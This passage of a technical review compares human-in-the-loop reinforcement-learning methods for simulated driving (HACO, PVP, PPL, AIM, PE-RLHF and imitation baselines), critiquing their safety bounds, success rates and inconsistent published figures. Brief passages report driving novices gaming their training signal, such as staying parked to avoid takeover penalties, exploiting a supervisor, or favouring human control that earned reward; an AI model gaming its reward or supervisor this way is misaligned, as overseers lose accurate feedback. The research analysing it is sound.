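Penalizing takeovers too bluntly causes the opposite failure. When Li and colleagues replaced the cosine-based penalty with a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the novice learned to stay parked at the start. They attribute this to late takeovers, which penalize the novice for correct actions as well as wrong ones. If moving brings penalties however well the novice drives, staying still looks like the best choice. The car must have moved a little, though, because it earned an average return of 23 in testing, compared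 with 349 for the full HACO method, and the simulator rewards only progress, speed and arrival.

In another test, the human took over less often but drove for longer each time, and the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.397. HACO penalizes only the first step of a takeover, so long takeovers leave it with fewer penalties to learn from. During long takeovers, the human also drives in more situations that the novice might have handled alone. A single run is not enough to separate these explanations, or to rule out that the person performed worse than usual. If the result holds, it is inconvenient for the person, who has to judge the novice's driving continually and make many short corrections, whereas Hug-DRL's participants could look away for most of the training.

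Li and colleagues ran some of these altered versions only once. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, repeated all three tests with a closely related method that also penalizes disturbance to the traffic behind. Their success rates were 0.02 without a takeover cost, 0.02 with a fixed cost, and 0.397 with rarer takeovers. These rates match those of Li and colleagues to three decimal places, which would be a striking coincidence for separate experiments with human drivers. Some of the baseline results, including PPO's in CARLA, also match to the last digit. The second paper therefore adds little independent support. EGPO's five runs are better evidence that a novice can learn to exploit its supervisor, although EGPO's supervisor was a program.

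### Dependence on one attentive person

One person supervised each HACO run, and the main MetaDrive experiment had three runs. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.04, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.93 for the average. SAC's five runs had a standard deviation of 0.18, so either method could be better even though their averages are nearly equal. HG-DAgger and IWR had one run each. The small spread between HACO's three runs also does not show that another team would get the same result, since Peng, Mo and colleagues later measured a success rate of 0.139 for HACO, and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) reports 0.11 after a shorter training run.

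Li and colleagues support their claim of safe training with a mathematical bound as well. It assumes that the human takes an unsafe action with probability at most ε in any state and rarely lets an unsafe one pass. A small number κ measures these oversights, and K measures the range of actions that the human tolerates. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is then, as printed, at most

(ε + κ + γε²K / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

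The square on ε appears to be a mistake, since the preceding lines of the proof contain ε to the first power and nothing in the last step squares it. With ε and κ both at 0.001, K at 1 and γ at 0.99, the printed bound is 0.21 and the corrected one is 10.1, on a scale where failing at every step would give 100. The person driving alone would have a bound of 0.1. The corrected bound is a worst case, and a careful person may keep the car much safer than that, but it guarantees far less than the printed one.

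Both versions also require the human to be reliable in every state, including the last minutes of a session. Xue, An and Yan object in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that such methods depend heavily on people taking over accurately and driving almost perfectly while in control. Li and colleagues tried to limit fatigue by keeping sessions to about an hour, followed by at least three hours of rest, but they did not test HACO with tired, distracted or unskilled people.

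Even an attentive human can teach unwanted habits. Participants usually intervened by slowing the car, so HACO learned to drive slowly and to give way often at junctions. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Huang and colleagues compared one drive in which the HACO car stopped three times and sometimes braked very hard, while their own car stopped once, at a roundabout. They selected this example themselves, but it fits the way HACO learns. The human's braking receives a high proxy value, and neither the entropy term nor the takeover cost encourages the novice to make progress.

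Li and colleagues worked only in simulators because testing in real cars would endanger participants. People in a real car would probably take over earlier than people at a screen, since a late takeover could injure them. Earlier takeovers would give HACO the frequent corrections it seems to learn from best, but those corrections would come from milder situations, so the novice would see fewer examples of how to recover from dangerous ones.

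## Proxy values and predicted trajectories, 2023–2025

HACO's training ranks the human's action above the novice's without assigning either a fixed value. In 2023 the same research group introduced Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which replaces the ranking with fixed values of +1 for the human's action and −1 for the overridden action. PVP has no reward function or separate takeover cost.

### Two fixed values

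Peng and colleagues keep two stores of data. Steps that the novice drives go into a novice buffer. When the human holds down a button and drives, each step goes into a human buffer, together with the action a_n that the novice would have taken. On the steps in the human buffer, training minimizes

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

and the novice learns to pick whichever action has the highest value. Multiplied out, the loss is

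Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_n)² + 2 + 2 · (Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h))

The last term is twice HACO's ranking loss. PVP adds the squared terms, which stop the values from growing. In HACO, a step of human driving works like a reward of ½, so with a discount factor γ of 0.99, and ignoring entropy, values could climb toward ½ / (1 − 0.99) = 50. In PVP, they stay close to the range from −1 to +1 because every label is either −1 or +1 and every other value is a later value discounted by γ.

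When Peng and colleagues put the plain ranking loss back into PVP, the values became much larger, and the human's actions became hard to tell from the novice's by their values. They also found that extreme human actions gained value without limit, so the novice soon copied them. This matters most with a gamepad, because people tend to push the stick all the way over.

The second part of the loss is temporal-difference learning, which spreads the two values to steps that nobody labelled. For every step in either buffer, it minimizes

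(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))²

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The driving versions of PVP use TD3, the algorithm behind Hug-DRL, in which the novice's own next action stands in for the best one. Suppose the human takes over at a certain point on the road. As long as the novice would still make its mistake there, its choice is worth about −1, so the value of the step before moves toward −0.99 and that of the tenth step before toward −0.90. Once the novice has learned the correction, those values turn positive. Driving into trouble therefore looks bad for as long as the novice cannot get out of it, which may be why PVP works without HACO's takeover cost. When Peng and colleagues switched temporal-difference learning off, the test success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%.

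### Why rewards of +1 and −1 fail

The seemingly simpler method of giving the novice a reward of +1 for the human's action and −1 for its own would not work for the novice's action, because a reward belongs to a complete transition, made up of a state, the action that the car carried out and the state that followed. The car never carried out the overridden action, so there is no next state from which to compute a target value. Carrying out the action to observe the next state would cause the accident that the human had just prevented.

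So only the +1 can enter training, and every step of human driving then adds reward. With γ at 0.99, a novice that kept the human in control forever would receive a total of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, while one that drove perfectly by itself would receive nothing. As a result, the novice that Peng and colleagues trained this way kept misbehaving. PVP's labels avoid the problem because they are targets for the value itself, so they need no next state and do not add up while the human keeps driving.

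### Balanced buffers and a steadier novice

As the novice improves, takeovers become rare and human steps make up a smaller share of the data. If the human had driven 5% of all steps, a random batch of 100 would contain about five human steps. PVP instead draws 50 from the human buffer and 50 from the novice buffer. Peng and colleagues had seen a novice repeatedly fail to accelerate at the start of a drive, although the human had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so those demonstrations were rarely sampled from among thousands of other steps.

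The other change is that PVP's novice is deterministic: it always does the same thing in the same situation, whereas HACO's draws its actions at random from a distribution. The people supervising novices like HACO's found their jittery driving tiring to watch and hard to correct, especially when the car suddenly swerved toward the side of the road.

Peng and colleagues tested these choices one at a time in CARLA, with 24,000 training steps for the full method.

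| Version | Human steps | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PVP | 6,600 | 73% |
| With the simulator's reward added | 4,400 | 47% |
| Without balanced buffers | 2,800 | 33% |
| Without the novice's own driving data | 4,200 | 33% |
| With the plain ranking loss | 8,000 | 27% |
| With a randomly acting novice | 12,300 | 20% |

The differences are large, but each success rate appears to come from only 15 drives, since the rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 15. Only the full method has a reported spread between runs. Peng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each training run, which inflates every reported rate. A policy with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in at least 11 of 15 drives about a fifth of the time, so over ten checkpoints it would probably do so at least once. This makes the gap between 73% and 47% less certain. Making the novice deterministic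 is also not an improvement in itself, since the same change to HACO lowered its success rate from 40% to 20%.

### Three simulators and a questionnaire

In MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues tried PVP with three control devices. Each row of the table covers 40,000 training steps, or a little over an hour of driving.

| Device | Steps driven by the human | Safety cost in training | Test success rate | Safety cost per test drive |
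|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Steering wheel | 10,300 | 12 | 81% | 1.54 |
| Gamepad | 7,400 | 21 | 92% | 1.31 |

TD3, trained with a reward function and no human, reached a 70% success rate after a million steps, with a training safety cost of 1,740. That is over twenty times PVP's safety cost with the keyboard, but TD3 also trained for 25 times as many steps. Per 1,000 steps, the safety cost was 1.9 for PVP and 1.7 for TD3, so human supervision with a keyboard made training much shorter but no safer per step. With the steering wheel, PVP's safety cost was only 0.3 per 1,000 steps, though the wheel and gamepad figures have no reported spread and may come from single runs.

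PVP's finished policy also hit things more often than TD3's. Its safety cost per test drive was 0.90 with the keyboard, against 0.47 for TD3 and 0.39 for a human. When Peng and colleagues also gave PVP the simulator's reward, which penalizes crashes, its success rate fell to 76%, but its safety cost fell too, to 30 in training and 0.77 per test drive. Takeovers alone were evidently better at teaching the novice to reach its destination than to avoid collisions.

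In CARLA, the novice saw a bird's-eye picture of the road. It completed 92% of the route on average and finished 73% of its drives, while TD3 and PPO finished none after a million steps. The training and test drives were in the same town, so the results are weak evidence of how the novice would drive on unfamiliar roads.

The third simulator was the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Peng and colleagues trained the novice on two stretches of road with moderate traffic and tested it on a third. The novice learned the task in 16 minutes and 20,000 steps. The human drove for 1,200 of those steps, or about a minute. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to reach a similar result. The novice received distance readings and its position on the road from the game's software, so it did not have to interpret the game's images. The test also covered only one short route, which is limited evidence of how well the novice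 drives.

Five students with driving licences and video-game experience then rated the methods from 1 to 5. A higher score on the stress question means a more relaxed supervisor. PVP scored 4.7 and HACO 2.3, which fits the complaints about jittery driving. But intervention weighted regression, a plain imitation method, scored 4.5, so PVP's values cannot explain much of the low stress. PVP's lead was clearer on whether the car did what the participants wanted (4.8 against 4.0) and how well it learned (4.8 against 3.7). Each person apparently gave several ratings, because five whole-number scores cannot average 4.7. Repeated ratings from five people are weaker evidence than the same number of ratings from different people.

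### Showing the human where the car is heading

A person supervising PVP has to guess where the car will be a second from now. People who guess well take over early, so the recordings contain few of the dangerous states that the novice will reach on its own.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL), from the same group, addresses both difficulties with one prediction.

1. Once a second, the novice proposes an action. The computer predicts the car's path over the next ten steps if the car holds that action throughout.
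2. The screen shows the path as a row of dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a crash.
3. The human decides whether to drive for the next second.
4. At each step of a takeover, the computer records the human's action a_h and the novice's proposal a_n, and predicts where a_n would have taken the car.
5. For the current state and each of the next L predicted states, it stores a preference for a_h over a_n.

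After Bi and colleagues extended corrections back to the moments before a late takeover, PPL extended them forward to states that the car never reached because the human stepped in.

The loss has two parts:

−log σ(β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃)) − log π(a_h | s)

Each part is an average over its own data. The first is a preference loss on the stored preferences, where s̃ is a current or predicted state, π(a | s̃) is the probability density that the novice gives to an action, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The second is ordinary behavioral cloning on the states s where the human drove. The researchers set β to 0.1. At that value, the preference loss is 0.69 if the novice gives both actions the same density, 0.81 if it gives its own action ten times the density of the human's, and 0.58 if it gives the human's action ten times the density of its own. This loss comes from work on language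 models, where it trains a model to prefer one text to another.

### How far ahead to copy a correction

PPL's weak point is its assumption that the human would do the same thing in all L predicted states. Suppose the car is drifting toward a traffic cone at 10 metres per second and the human steers gently left. After four steps, the car would be 4 metres closer to the cone and would need a sharper turn, but steering gently left would still be better than going straight. After ten, it might already have hit the cone, and the stored preference would be meaningless. But if L is too small, the data again contain few dangerous states.

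A theorem in the paper expresses this trade-off. The gap between the human's expected return and the novice's is of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

where ε measures how well the novice fits the preferences, δ_pref how far the stored pairs of actions differ from what the human and the novice would really do in those states, and δ_dist how far the stored states differ from the ones the novice visits. A larger L raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist.

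This helps in thinking about L but cannot be used to choose its value. Both δ terms are total variation distances, which run from 0 to 1, and the distance between a finite set of recorded points and a continuous distribution is always 1. In a driving simulator, where positions and steering angles vary continuously, both terms as defined therefore equal 1 whatever L is. The researchers found the best value by trial. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps (0.4 seconds) and declined beyond that.

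### Results with people and with a program

With human supervisors, PPL reached a test success rate of 76% in MetaDrive after 12 minutes of training. This took 10,000 steps, and the human drove 2,900 of them. PVP reached 46% in the same number of steps, with the human driving 4,900. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 50 test drives per run. The standard deviations were 7 and 8 percentage points, much smaller than the 30-point difference. These results show that PPL learned faster, but not that it ends up with a higher success rate, since PVP had reached 86% after 40,000 steps in its own paper. The comparison also leaves out how often the trained policies crashed.

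To find out which parts of PPL mattered, the researchers replaced the human with a trained program. After 10,000 steps, the full method succeeded in 81% of test drives, behavioral cloning alone in 42%, and training on preferences alone in 4%. Both halves of each preference were necessary. Success fell to 45% when random actions replaced the expert's and to 38% when they replaced the novice's. The preferences therefore account for much of the gain, at least when the expert is a program that responds without delay.

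It is less clear how much the dots help the human, who still has to watch throughout. The researchers argue that the display spares people the effort of anticipating the car's movements, but they measured effort by counting the steps people drove and did not ask how tired anyone felt.

The predictions also came from running the simulator ahead of time, which no real car can do. A simpler predictor, which models the car as a bicycle and assumes all other traffic is stationary, did almost as well, with a success rate of 78%. In that test, the program took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or was too slow. On a road, this predictor would show green dots just before another driver pulled out, and a person who relied on the dots might react later than one watching only the road.

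### A novice that asks for help

Cai and colleagues tried to remove the need for a human to watch the novice. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) is robot-gated and uses PVP's values with the signs reversed. A value network learns to assign −1 to the human's actions and +1 to any novice action that differs from the human's by more than a set amount. A high value therefore means a human would probably step in. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier steps, so the novice can request help before making a mistake.

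The human expert supervises the first two drives in the usual way. After that, the novice requests help when the value of its intended action exceeds a threshold set so that 5% of its stored driving is above it. The expert keeps control until the squared difference between the expert's and the novice's actions falls to the average for the expert's recorded data. The program computes both limits from its data, so nobody has to set them by hand as in EnsembleDAgger, and it keeps updating the first limit during training.

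The novice learns simply by imitating the expert's driving, as in HG-DAgger, so any advantage comes from when AIM requests help. In a small test with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM soon requested help only near the obstacles, and after 4,000 steps it no longer requested any. ThriftyDAgger, which relies on disagreement between networks, was still requesting help at the same places.

Cai and colleagues compared the methods on a budget of 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, in which watching costs as much as driving.

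| Method | Who decides | Expert's driving steps | Total steps | Test success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novice | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| AIM | Novice | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |

AIM almost matched its expert, which succeeded in 84% of drives. For the same amount of attention, its novice drove nearly four times as far as those trained with HG-DAgger or PVP. Most of this advantage comes from the attention budget's assumption that nobody has to pay attention between requests. Measured against total driving, AIM had no such lead over PVP. After about 5,000 steps, their novices deviated from the expert's action equally often in moments that called for hard braking or a sharp turn.

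AIM's success rate fell to 57% without temporal-difference learning and to 61% when rewards replaced the fixed values. Peng and colleagues saw complete failure with rewards. AIM's drop may have been smaller because its novice does not learn to drive from these values and so cannot benefit from summoning the expert.

### When the call does not come

A person watches a human-gated novice and can step in when it makes a mistake, but if AIM fails to request help, nobody corrects the mistake. Cai and colleagues do not report how many crashes happened during training, so the harm from missed requests is unknown. It could be high early on, when the value network has been trained on only two supervised drives and the novice is at its worst.

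The threshold also creates a risk because it is relative. 5% of the stored driving always lies above it, however well or badly the novice drives. If a novice drove dangerously a fifth of the time, most of those moments would still fall below the threshold.

The expert was also a program, which can take the wheel within a tenth of a second. A person who had been told they could look away would need longer. At 40 kilometres per hour, the car would travel 22 metres during a two-second delay and probably reach the obstacle that prompted the request.

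AIM therefore looks most useful in simulators, where a missed request for help only means a restart, and where it could allow much more training from each hour of an expert's time.

### Supervisors who make mistakes

PVP, PPL and AIM all assume that the expert's corrections are right, so Xue, An and Yan's objection about near-perfect supervisors applies to them as much as to HACO.

HAIM-DRL, the relative of HACO that also penalizes disturbance to other traffic, makes the same assumption more openly. Huang and colleagues used one human supervisor with seven years of driving experience, and required that this person fail no more than once. What they add is a second teacher, in the form of the traffic behind. A standard model of how drivers follow one another predicts the average speed of the following cars after the novice's action, and the novice pays a cost of

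1 − exp(−(v_later − v_now))

when its acceleration crosses a threshold. As printed, the formula has the wrong sign for its purpose. If the novice slows the following cars by 1 metre per second, the cost is −1.72, which is a bonus, and if it lets them speed up by as much, the cost is 0.63. The released program may well differ, since the measured disturbance did go down.

After 30,000 steps in MetaDrive, of which the human drove about 7,800, HAIM-DRL had a test success rate of 85%, compared with 83% for HACO. The difference is within the variation between runs. Removing the traffic cost left HAIM-DRL's success rate at 85% but raised the disturbance rate from 2.3% to 3.5%, so the cost may make the car disrupt other traffic slightly less. In CARLA, the success rates were 38% for HAIM-DRL and 35% for HACO. *Sky-Drive* (2025), which describes a new simulation platform that includes HAIM-DRL, reports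 the same two figures, so it probably does not confirm them independently.

A later method from the same laboratory does account for bad corrections. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) used a traffic model as a backup for the human. In their method, PE-RLHF, the human still decides when to take over, but the car then carries out whichever action has the higher estimated value, the human's or the model's.

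One half of the model sets the speed. Its acceleration is

α · [1 − (v/v₀)^η − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed it would like to drive, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it would like to keep. The constant α is the maximum acceleration, and η controls how the car eases off as it nears v₀. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up to v₀. When the actual gap equals the desired one, the last term is 1 and the car slows down. The other half of the model changes lanes if the gain to the car, plus a weighted share of the gain or loss to the drivers behind, is large enough.

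Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a roadblock. The human takes over and steers left, and the car follows because the human's action has a higher value than the model's. When the human then steers too far and heads for the edge of the road, the model's action has the higher value, so the car carries that out instead.

They say that the trained policy will perform at least as well as the traffic model even if the human performs badly. But their theorem covers only the mixture of human and model that drives during takeovers, not the novice that learns from it, and it holds only if the estimated values are correct. Those estimates come from networks trained on a warm-up period of good driving, so they are least reliable in the unusual states where a bad correction would do the most harm. The networks also need a reward function, although the novice trains without one.

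Huang and colleagues trained and tested PE-RLHF in simulation, with human mentors supplying the takeovers. They report that it beat the methods they compared it with on safety, efficiency and performance in new scenarios, including when the quality of the human feedback varied.

The backup has no effect until the human takes over, so it can correct bad steering but not inattention. A bound that Peng and colleagues proved for PVP suggests that inattention is the larger problem. If κ is again the rate of missed takeovers, ε the rate of bad actions while the human drives, and ψ the share of steps that the human drives, then the expected discounted number of bad actions during training is at most

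(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ and ε both at 0.001, γ at 0.99 and ψ at 0.37, as in the keyboard experiment, the bound is 0.137. Perfect steering (ε = 0) would lower it to 0.1, and perfect attention (κ = 0) would lower it to 0.037. The proof assumes people are as reliable during takeovers as at other times, which is generous because takeovers come at the hardest moments. Even so, ε would have to be almost three times κ for bad steering to add as much to the bound as missed takeovers.

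## Why published collision and takeover figures disagree

In the paper that introduced HACO, the HACO novice reached the destination in 83% of test drives. The same three authors, with two colleagues, trained HACO again for their paper on Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), and the success rate was 13.9%, in the same simulator and with 10,000 more training steps. The average test return also fell, from 349 to 143, so neither success rate looks like a misprint.

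### The same methods in four papers

HACO's scores vary the most from paper to paper, but other methods' scores vary too. The table gives test success rates in MetaDrive, all with human supervisors. Three columns come from the HACO paper, the PVP paper and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, all by the same research group. The fourth comes from a group at Tianjin University, whose paper *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares older methods with the group's own extension of PVP.

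| | Li and colleagues (HACO) | Peng and colleagues (PVP) | Li, Wang and colleagues | *Predictive Preference Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control device | Wheel | Keyboard | Wheel | Gamepad |
| Total steps | 30,000 (HACO), 50,000 (others) | 40,000–51,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| HACO | 83% | 13.9% | – | 11% |
| PVP | – | 85.7% | 81% | 46% |
| Intervention weighted regression | 64% | 46.5% | 70% | 23% |
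| HG-DAgger | 4% | 4.5% | 30% | – |
| Expert Intervention Learning | – | – | – | 1% |

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025) does not add a fifth set of measurements for HG-DAgger or intervention weighted regression, because its rows for both methods match the Tianjin results to the last digit, including training totals of 56.13 and 48.78 crashes.

The Tianjin column may not be fully independent, because some of its entries were probably taken from Peng and colleagues' earlier paper. Both papers report 0.898 crashes per test drive for PVP, with a standard deviation of 0.15, although Peng and colleagues' figure is for the keyboard and the Tianjin group used a wheel. Both also report a 97% success rate and 0.39 crashes per drive for their human drivers. A rate of 0.39 would mean 39 crashes over the Tianjin group's 100 recorded drives, which is Peng and colleagues' total, but the Tianjin table lists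 23.

Chance can explain part of the disagreement. Of the four papers, only *Predictive Preference Learning* reports five runs of every human-supervised method, and the success rate of intervention weighted regression had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. If single runs vary that much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Chance alone could then explain the gap between 64% and 46.5%, but not HACO's drop of 69 points.

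### Intervention weighted regression

Intervention weighted regression (IWR) comes from work on robot arms. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues objected that HG-DAgger discards everything the novice does by itself. A novice retrained only on corrections may change its behavior a lot from one round to the next, and then make mistakes in new places.

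IWR therefore keeps two datasets, one of steps that the human drove (I) and one of steps that the robot drove (R). It draws equal numbers from each and minimizes

(π(s_I) − a_I)² + (π(s_R) − a_R)²

where π(s) is the novice's action in state s and a is the recorded action. If the human controlled 2,000 of 10,000 steps, each human step counts four times as much as each robot step. The human's steps teach the correction, while the robot's own steps hold the new policy close to the old one.

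A weakness of the method for driving is that the novice also trains on the seconds just before each takeover, so it learns to repeat the mistake that made the human step in. The heavier weight on corrections may offset this, but the method doesn't mark those seconds as bad the way PVP's −1 or Expert Intervention Learning's penalty would.

On a simulated task of pushing a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded 87% of the time and HG-DAgger 75%. A version of IWR without the extra weight also reached 75%, so keeping the robot's data didn't by itself improve on HG-DAgger. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR averaged 88% and HG-DAgger 70%.

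Mandlekar and colleagues then trained each method on the data that the other had collected. This swap tests whether a method did worse only because its data were worse, since a human supervising a worse novice records different corrections. On the coffee task, IWR reached 86% with HG-DAgger's data, while HG-DAgger reached 72% with IWR's, so the learning rule accounted for most of the gap. None of the four MetaDrive comparisons in the table includes such a swap.

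### What changed between HACO's two results

The change of control device is the easiest suspect, and Peng and colleagues tested it. They trained HACO with three devices, apparently once each.

| HACO experiment | Steps | Driven by the human | Crashes in training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, wheel | 30,000 | 28% | 30 | 83% |
| PVP paper, wheel | 40,000 | 53% | 42 | 35.5% |
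| PVP paper, keyboard | 40,000 | 48% | 130 | 13.9% |
| PVP paper, gamepad | 40,000 | 71% | 55 | 0% |

The published explanation for the differences between control devices is that HACO's unbounded values reward extreme actions, which are most common with a gamepad. A keyboard changes the steering in small increments, and a wheel produces the fewest extreme actions. The order of the results fits this explanation. But HACO later reached 11% with a gamepad after only 10,000 steps, so the earlier 0% is uncertain. The device also cannot explain why HACO fell from 83% to 35.5% when both results used a wheel.

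The appendices document other changes. In the PVP paper, HACO's learning rate was 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, its training batches held 128 steps instead of 1,024, and its ranking loss had a temperature of 1 instead of 10. Peng and colleagues also wrote most of their code with a different software library, though they obtained MetaDrive baseline results from HACO's released code. Any of these changes could make a sensitive method perform badly, but nobody varied them one at a time, so their individual effects are unknown.

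Different takeover habits are another possible cause. In the original study, rarer and longer takeovers cut HACO's success rate to 39.7%, close to the 35.5% in the later wheel experiment. The supervisor in the later experiment also drove for about twice the share of steps. That could mean that the takeovers were longer, or that the novice was learning badly and needed more rescuing. Neither paper reports the number of takeovers, which would help distinguish these explanations.

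Peng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each policy, so 13.9% is already the best result from that run, which makes the disagreement harder to explain. The practice also favours methods that produce more versions to choose from, and HG-DAgger produces few because it retrains only a few times.

HACO's 11% success rate in *Predictive Preference Learning* is less surprising given that training stopped after 10,000 steps. PVP with a gamepad reached 92% after 40,000 steps in its own paper and 46% after 10,000 in this one. Supervisors of every interactive method could also switch control only once a second, which may have hurt HACO more than the others because it learns best from short, frequent takeovers. When a program replaced the human supervisor, HACO's success rate rose to 36%, slightly above IWR's 33%, although it had been well below IWR's with the human. The standard deviations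 were 15 and 11 points, so HACO's lead means little, but its earlier deficit evidently depended on who was supervising.

### Was HG-DAgger badly set up?

In the HACO paper, HG-DAgger had a success rate of 4% even though it started from 30,000 steps of recorded human driving. IWR started from the same number of steps, and each method then had four rounds of 5,000 steps. Their listed settings differ only in that IWR gives human steps extra weight.

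Li and colleagues conclude that HG-DAgger fails because a few important corrections get lost among the ordinary driving. Huang and colleagues and the Tianjin group offer the same explanation. It is plausible, since the first round would add at most 5,000 steps of corrections to the 30,000 recorded steps. It also fits the robot-arm results, where weighting accounted for the improvement. But the 4% and 64% figures come from single runs with human supervisors, and the Tianjin group got 30% from HG-DAgger with the same 30,000-step start and four rounds.

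Some of that difference may have nothing to do with people, because the results also differ for SAC and PPO, two reinforcement-learning algorithms that train without a human supervisor. SAC had about 2,760 crashes in a million steps in the HACO paper and 8,860 in the Tianjin one, while PPO's success rate was 69% in the HACO paper and 44% in the Tianjin one. Each figure averages five runs. The Tianjin group trained on 20 scenes instead of 50, so its tasks were different, and its software may have been too. Peng and colleagues' figures for SAC and PPO are identical to those in the HACO paper, so they can't help explain the difference.

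HG-DAgger seemed useless in MetaDrive but did much better in CARLA, where Peng and colleagues measured a success rate of 47%, against 40% for HACO and 60% for IWR. The CARLA novice drove in the town where it had trained, while the MetaDrive novice faced new maps. If 47% means 7 successes in 15 drives, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 73%, too wide to show a difference between HG-DAgger and HACO.

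*Predictive Preference Learning* tested IWR and Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) under harsher conditions, with a total budget of 10,000 steps, a third of what Li and colleagues had needed just to warm up IWR. EIL was also at a disadvantage because the original method, as Mandlekar and colleagues point out, works only with a fixed set of actions, whereas MetaDrive's steering and acceleration vary continuously. The 1% result is therefore for an adapted version of EIL. With programs as experts, EIL reached 11% in MetaDrive and 53% on a table-wiping task with a robot arm, where PVP reached 58%.

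All the HG-DAgger and IWR scores in the table come from people promoting another method. Even careful researchers may understate a baseline's performance, because they spend months adjusting their own method and perhaps a few days on the baseline, and every extra attempt takes up a human supervisor's time. Some studies skip the comparison. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) omits HG-DAgger from its MetaDrive tests because the expert in those tests was a program and HG-DAgger is meant for humans. This avoids an unfair result, but it also means readers have no HG-DAgger score to compare against.

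### Crashes per kilometre and per drive

Kelly and colleagues counted collisions per metre of test driving, while the later simulator studies count total crashes during training and crashes per test drive. The human and the novice share the driving during training, so the training total cannot be converted into a measure of how safely the trained novice drives alone.

MetaDrive's reward gives about one point per metre of progress, so crashes per test drive can be roughly converted to crashes per distance driven. The human driver in the PVP paper averaged 347.5 points. Up to 10 of those were for arriving and at most 30 were for speed over a drive of about 300 steps, so the route was roughly 310 to 340 metres long. The next table uses the same method for the HACO paper's results, assuming the same scale for progress and using that paper's 20 points for arriving.

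| Driver | Crashes per test drive | Approximate distance per drive | Crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.16 | 325 m | 0.5 |
| HACO | 0.79 | 320 m | 2.5 |
| IWR | 3.39 | 270 m | 12 |
| Behavioral cloning | 1.00 | 100 m | 10 |
| HG-DAgger | 2.38 | 105 m | 22 |

IWR has more crashes per drive than HG-DAgger but fewer per unit of distance, because its car travels more than twice as far. Counting crashes per drive makes a policy that fails early look safer. In the Tianjin table, behavioral cloning has the lowest figure, 0.12 crashes per test drive, but it never reached its destination.

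After conversion to the same unit, HG-DAgger's collision rate in MetaDrive is 36 times its 2018 rate, when its simulated novice had 0.6 collisions per kilometre starting from states below the doubt threshold. The two figures describe different tasks, so the increase does not show that the method became more dangerous. The 2018 car only had to pass parked vehicles on a one-way road, while MetaDrive has junctions, roundabouts and moving traffic.

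The word "crash" also has more than one meaning. Peng and colleagues define the safety cost as a number of crashes, but according to their appendix, it increases by 1 at every time step in which the car touches something. At ten steps a second, scraping along a barrier for half a second would count as five crashes. Li and colleagues report a training total of 38.35 crashes for HG-DAgger, though they ran it only once and a count from a single run should be a whole number. The total may be an average from part of the run, scaled up to the full length.

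*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) defines the crash rate differently again, as the share of MetaDrive drives ended by a collision, so it cannot exceed 100%. This definition also changes the success rate. A car that clips a traffic cone and then reaches its destination would count as a success in the HACO paper but as a failure under this definition.

### Time at the wheel and number of takeovers

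HACO's supervisor drove for 8,316 steps, or about 14 of the 50 minutes. This gives the takeover rate, 28%, but not the takeover frequency. The supervisor could have taken over every half minute for about eight seconds (100 takeovers) or every three seconds for less than a second (1,000 takeovers), which are very different workloads. HACO's program has to identify the first step of each takeover to penalize it, so the number of takeovers would have been easy to record.

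*Predictive Preference Learning* gives enough detail to calculate an upper limit on the number of takeovers. Supervisors took control for at least one second, or ten steps, at a time. The new method's 10,000-step run included 2,900 human steps, so it had at most 290 takeovers, while PVP's had at most 490. The true numbers could be much lower, because neighbouring seconds of control may belong to one takeover.

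The published takeover rates for HG-DAgger may be too high because they include steps recorded before the novice started driving. In the PVP paper, the human supplied 39,000 of HG-DAgger's 51,000 steps, or 76%. Both counts very probably include the 30,000 steps the human drove first. If so, the human drove 9,000 of the 21,000 interactive steps, or 43%. The same calculation would reduce the Tianjin group's 70% to about 25%.

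The published figures do not show that a low takeover rate means safe training. When using the keyboard, PVP's supervisor drove 37% of the time, and training had 76.8 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 1.9 per 1,000 steps. HG-DAgger had a takeover rate of 76% and 56 crashes in 51,000 steps, or 1.1 per 1,000.

Whether HG-DAgger was safer than PVP depends on whether its 56 crashes include the 39 in the recorded human driving. If they do, only 17 happened during the 21,000 steps of interactive training, or 0.8 per 1,000 steps, which is less than half PVP's rate. If they do not, all 56 happened during those steps, or 2.7 per 1,000, which is about 40% higher than PVP's rate.

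More human driving doesn't guarantee safety. In those recordings, the human driving alone had 1.3 crashes per 1,000 steps. PVP's training with a steering wheel had only 0.3, although the human was in control just 26% of the time. The control device and the supervisor's attention can evidently matter more than how much of the time the human drives.

### What a fair comparison would report

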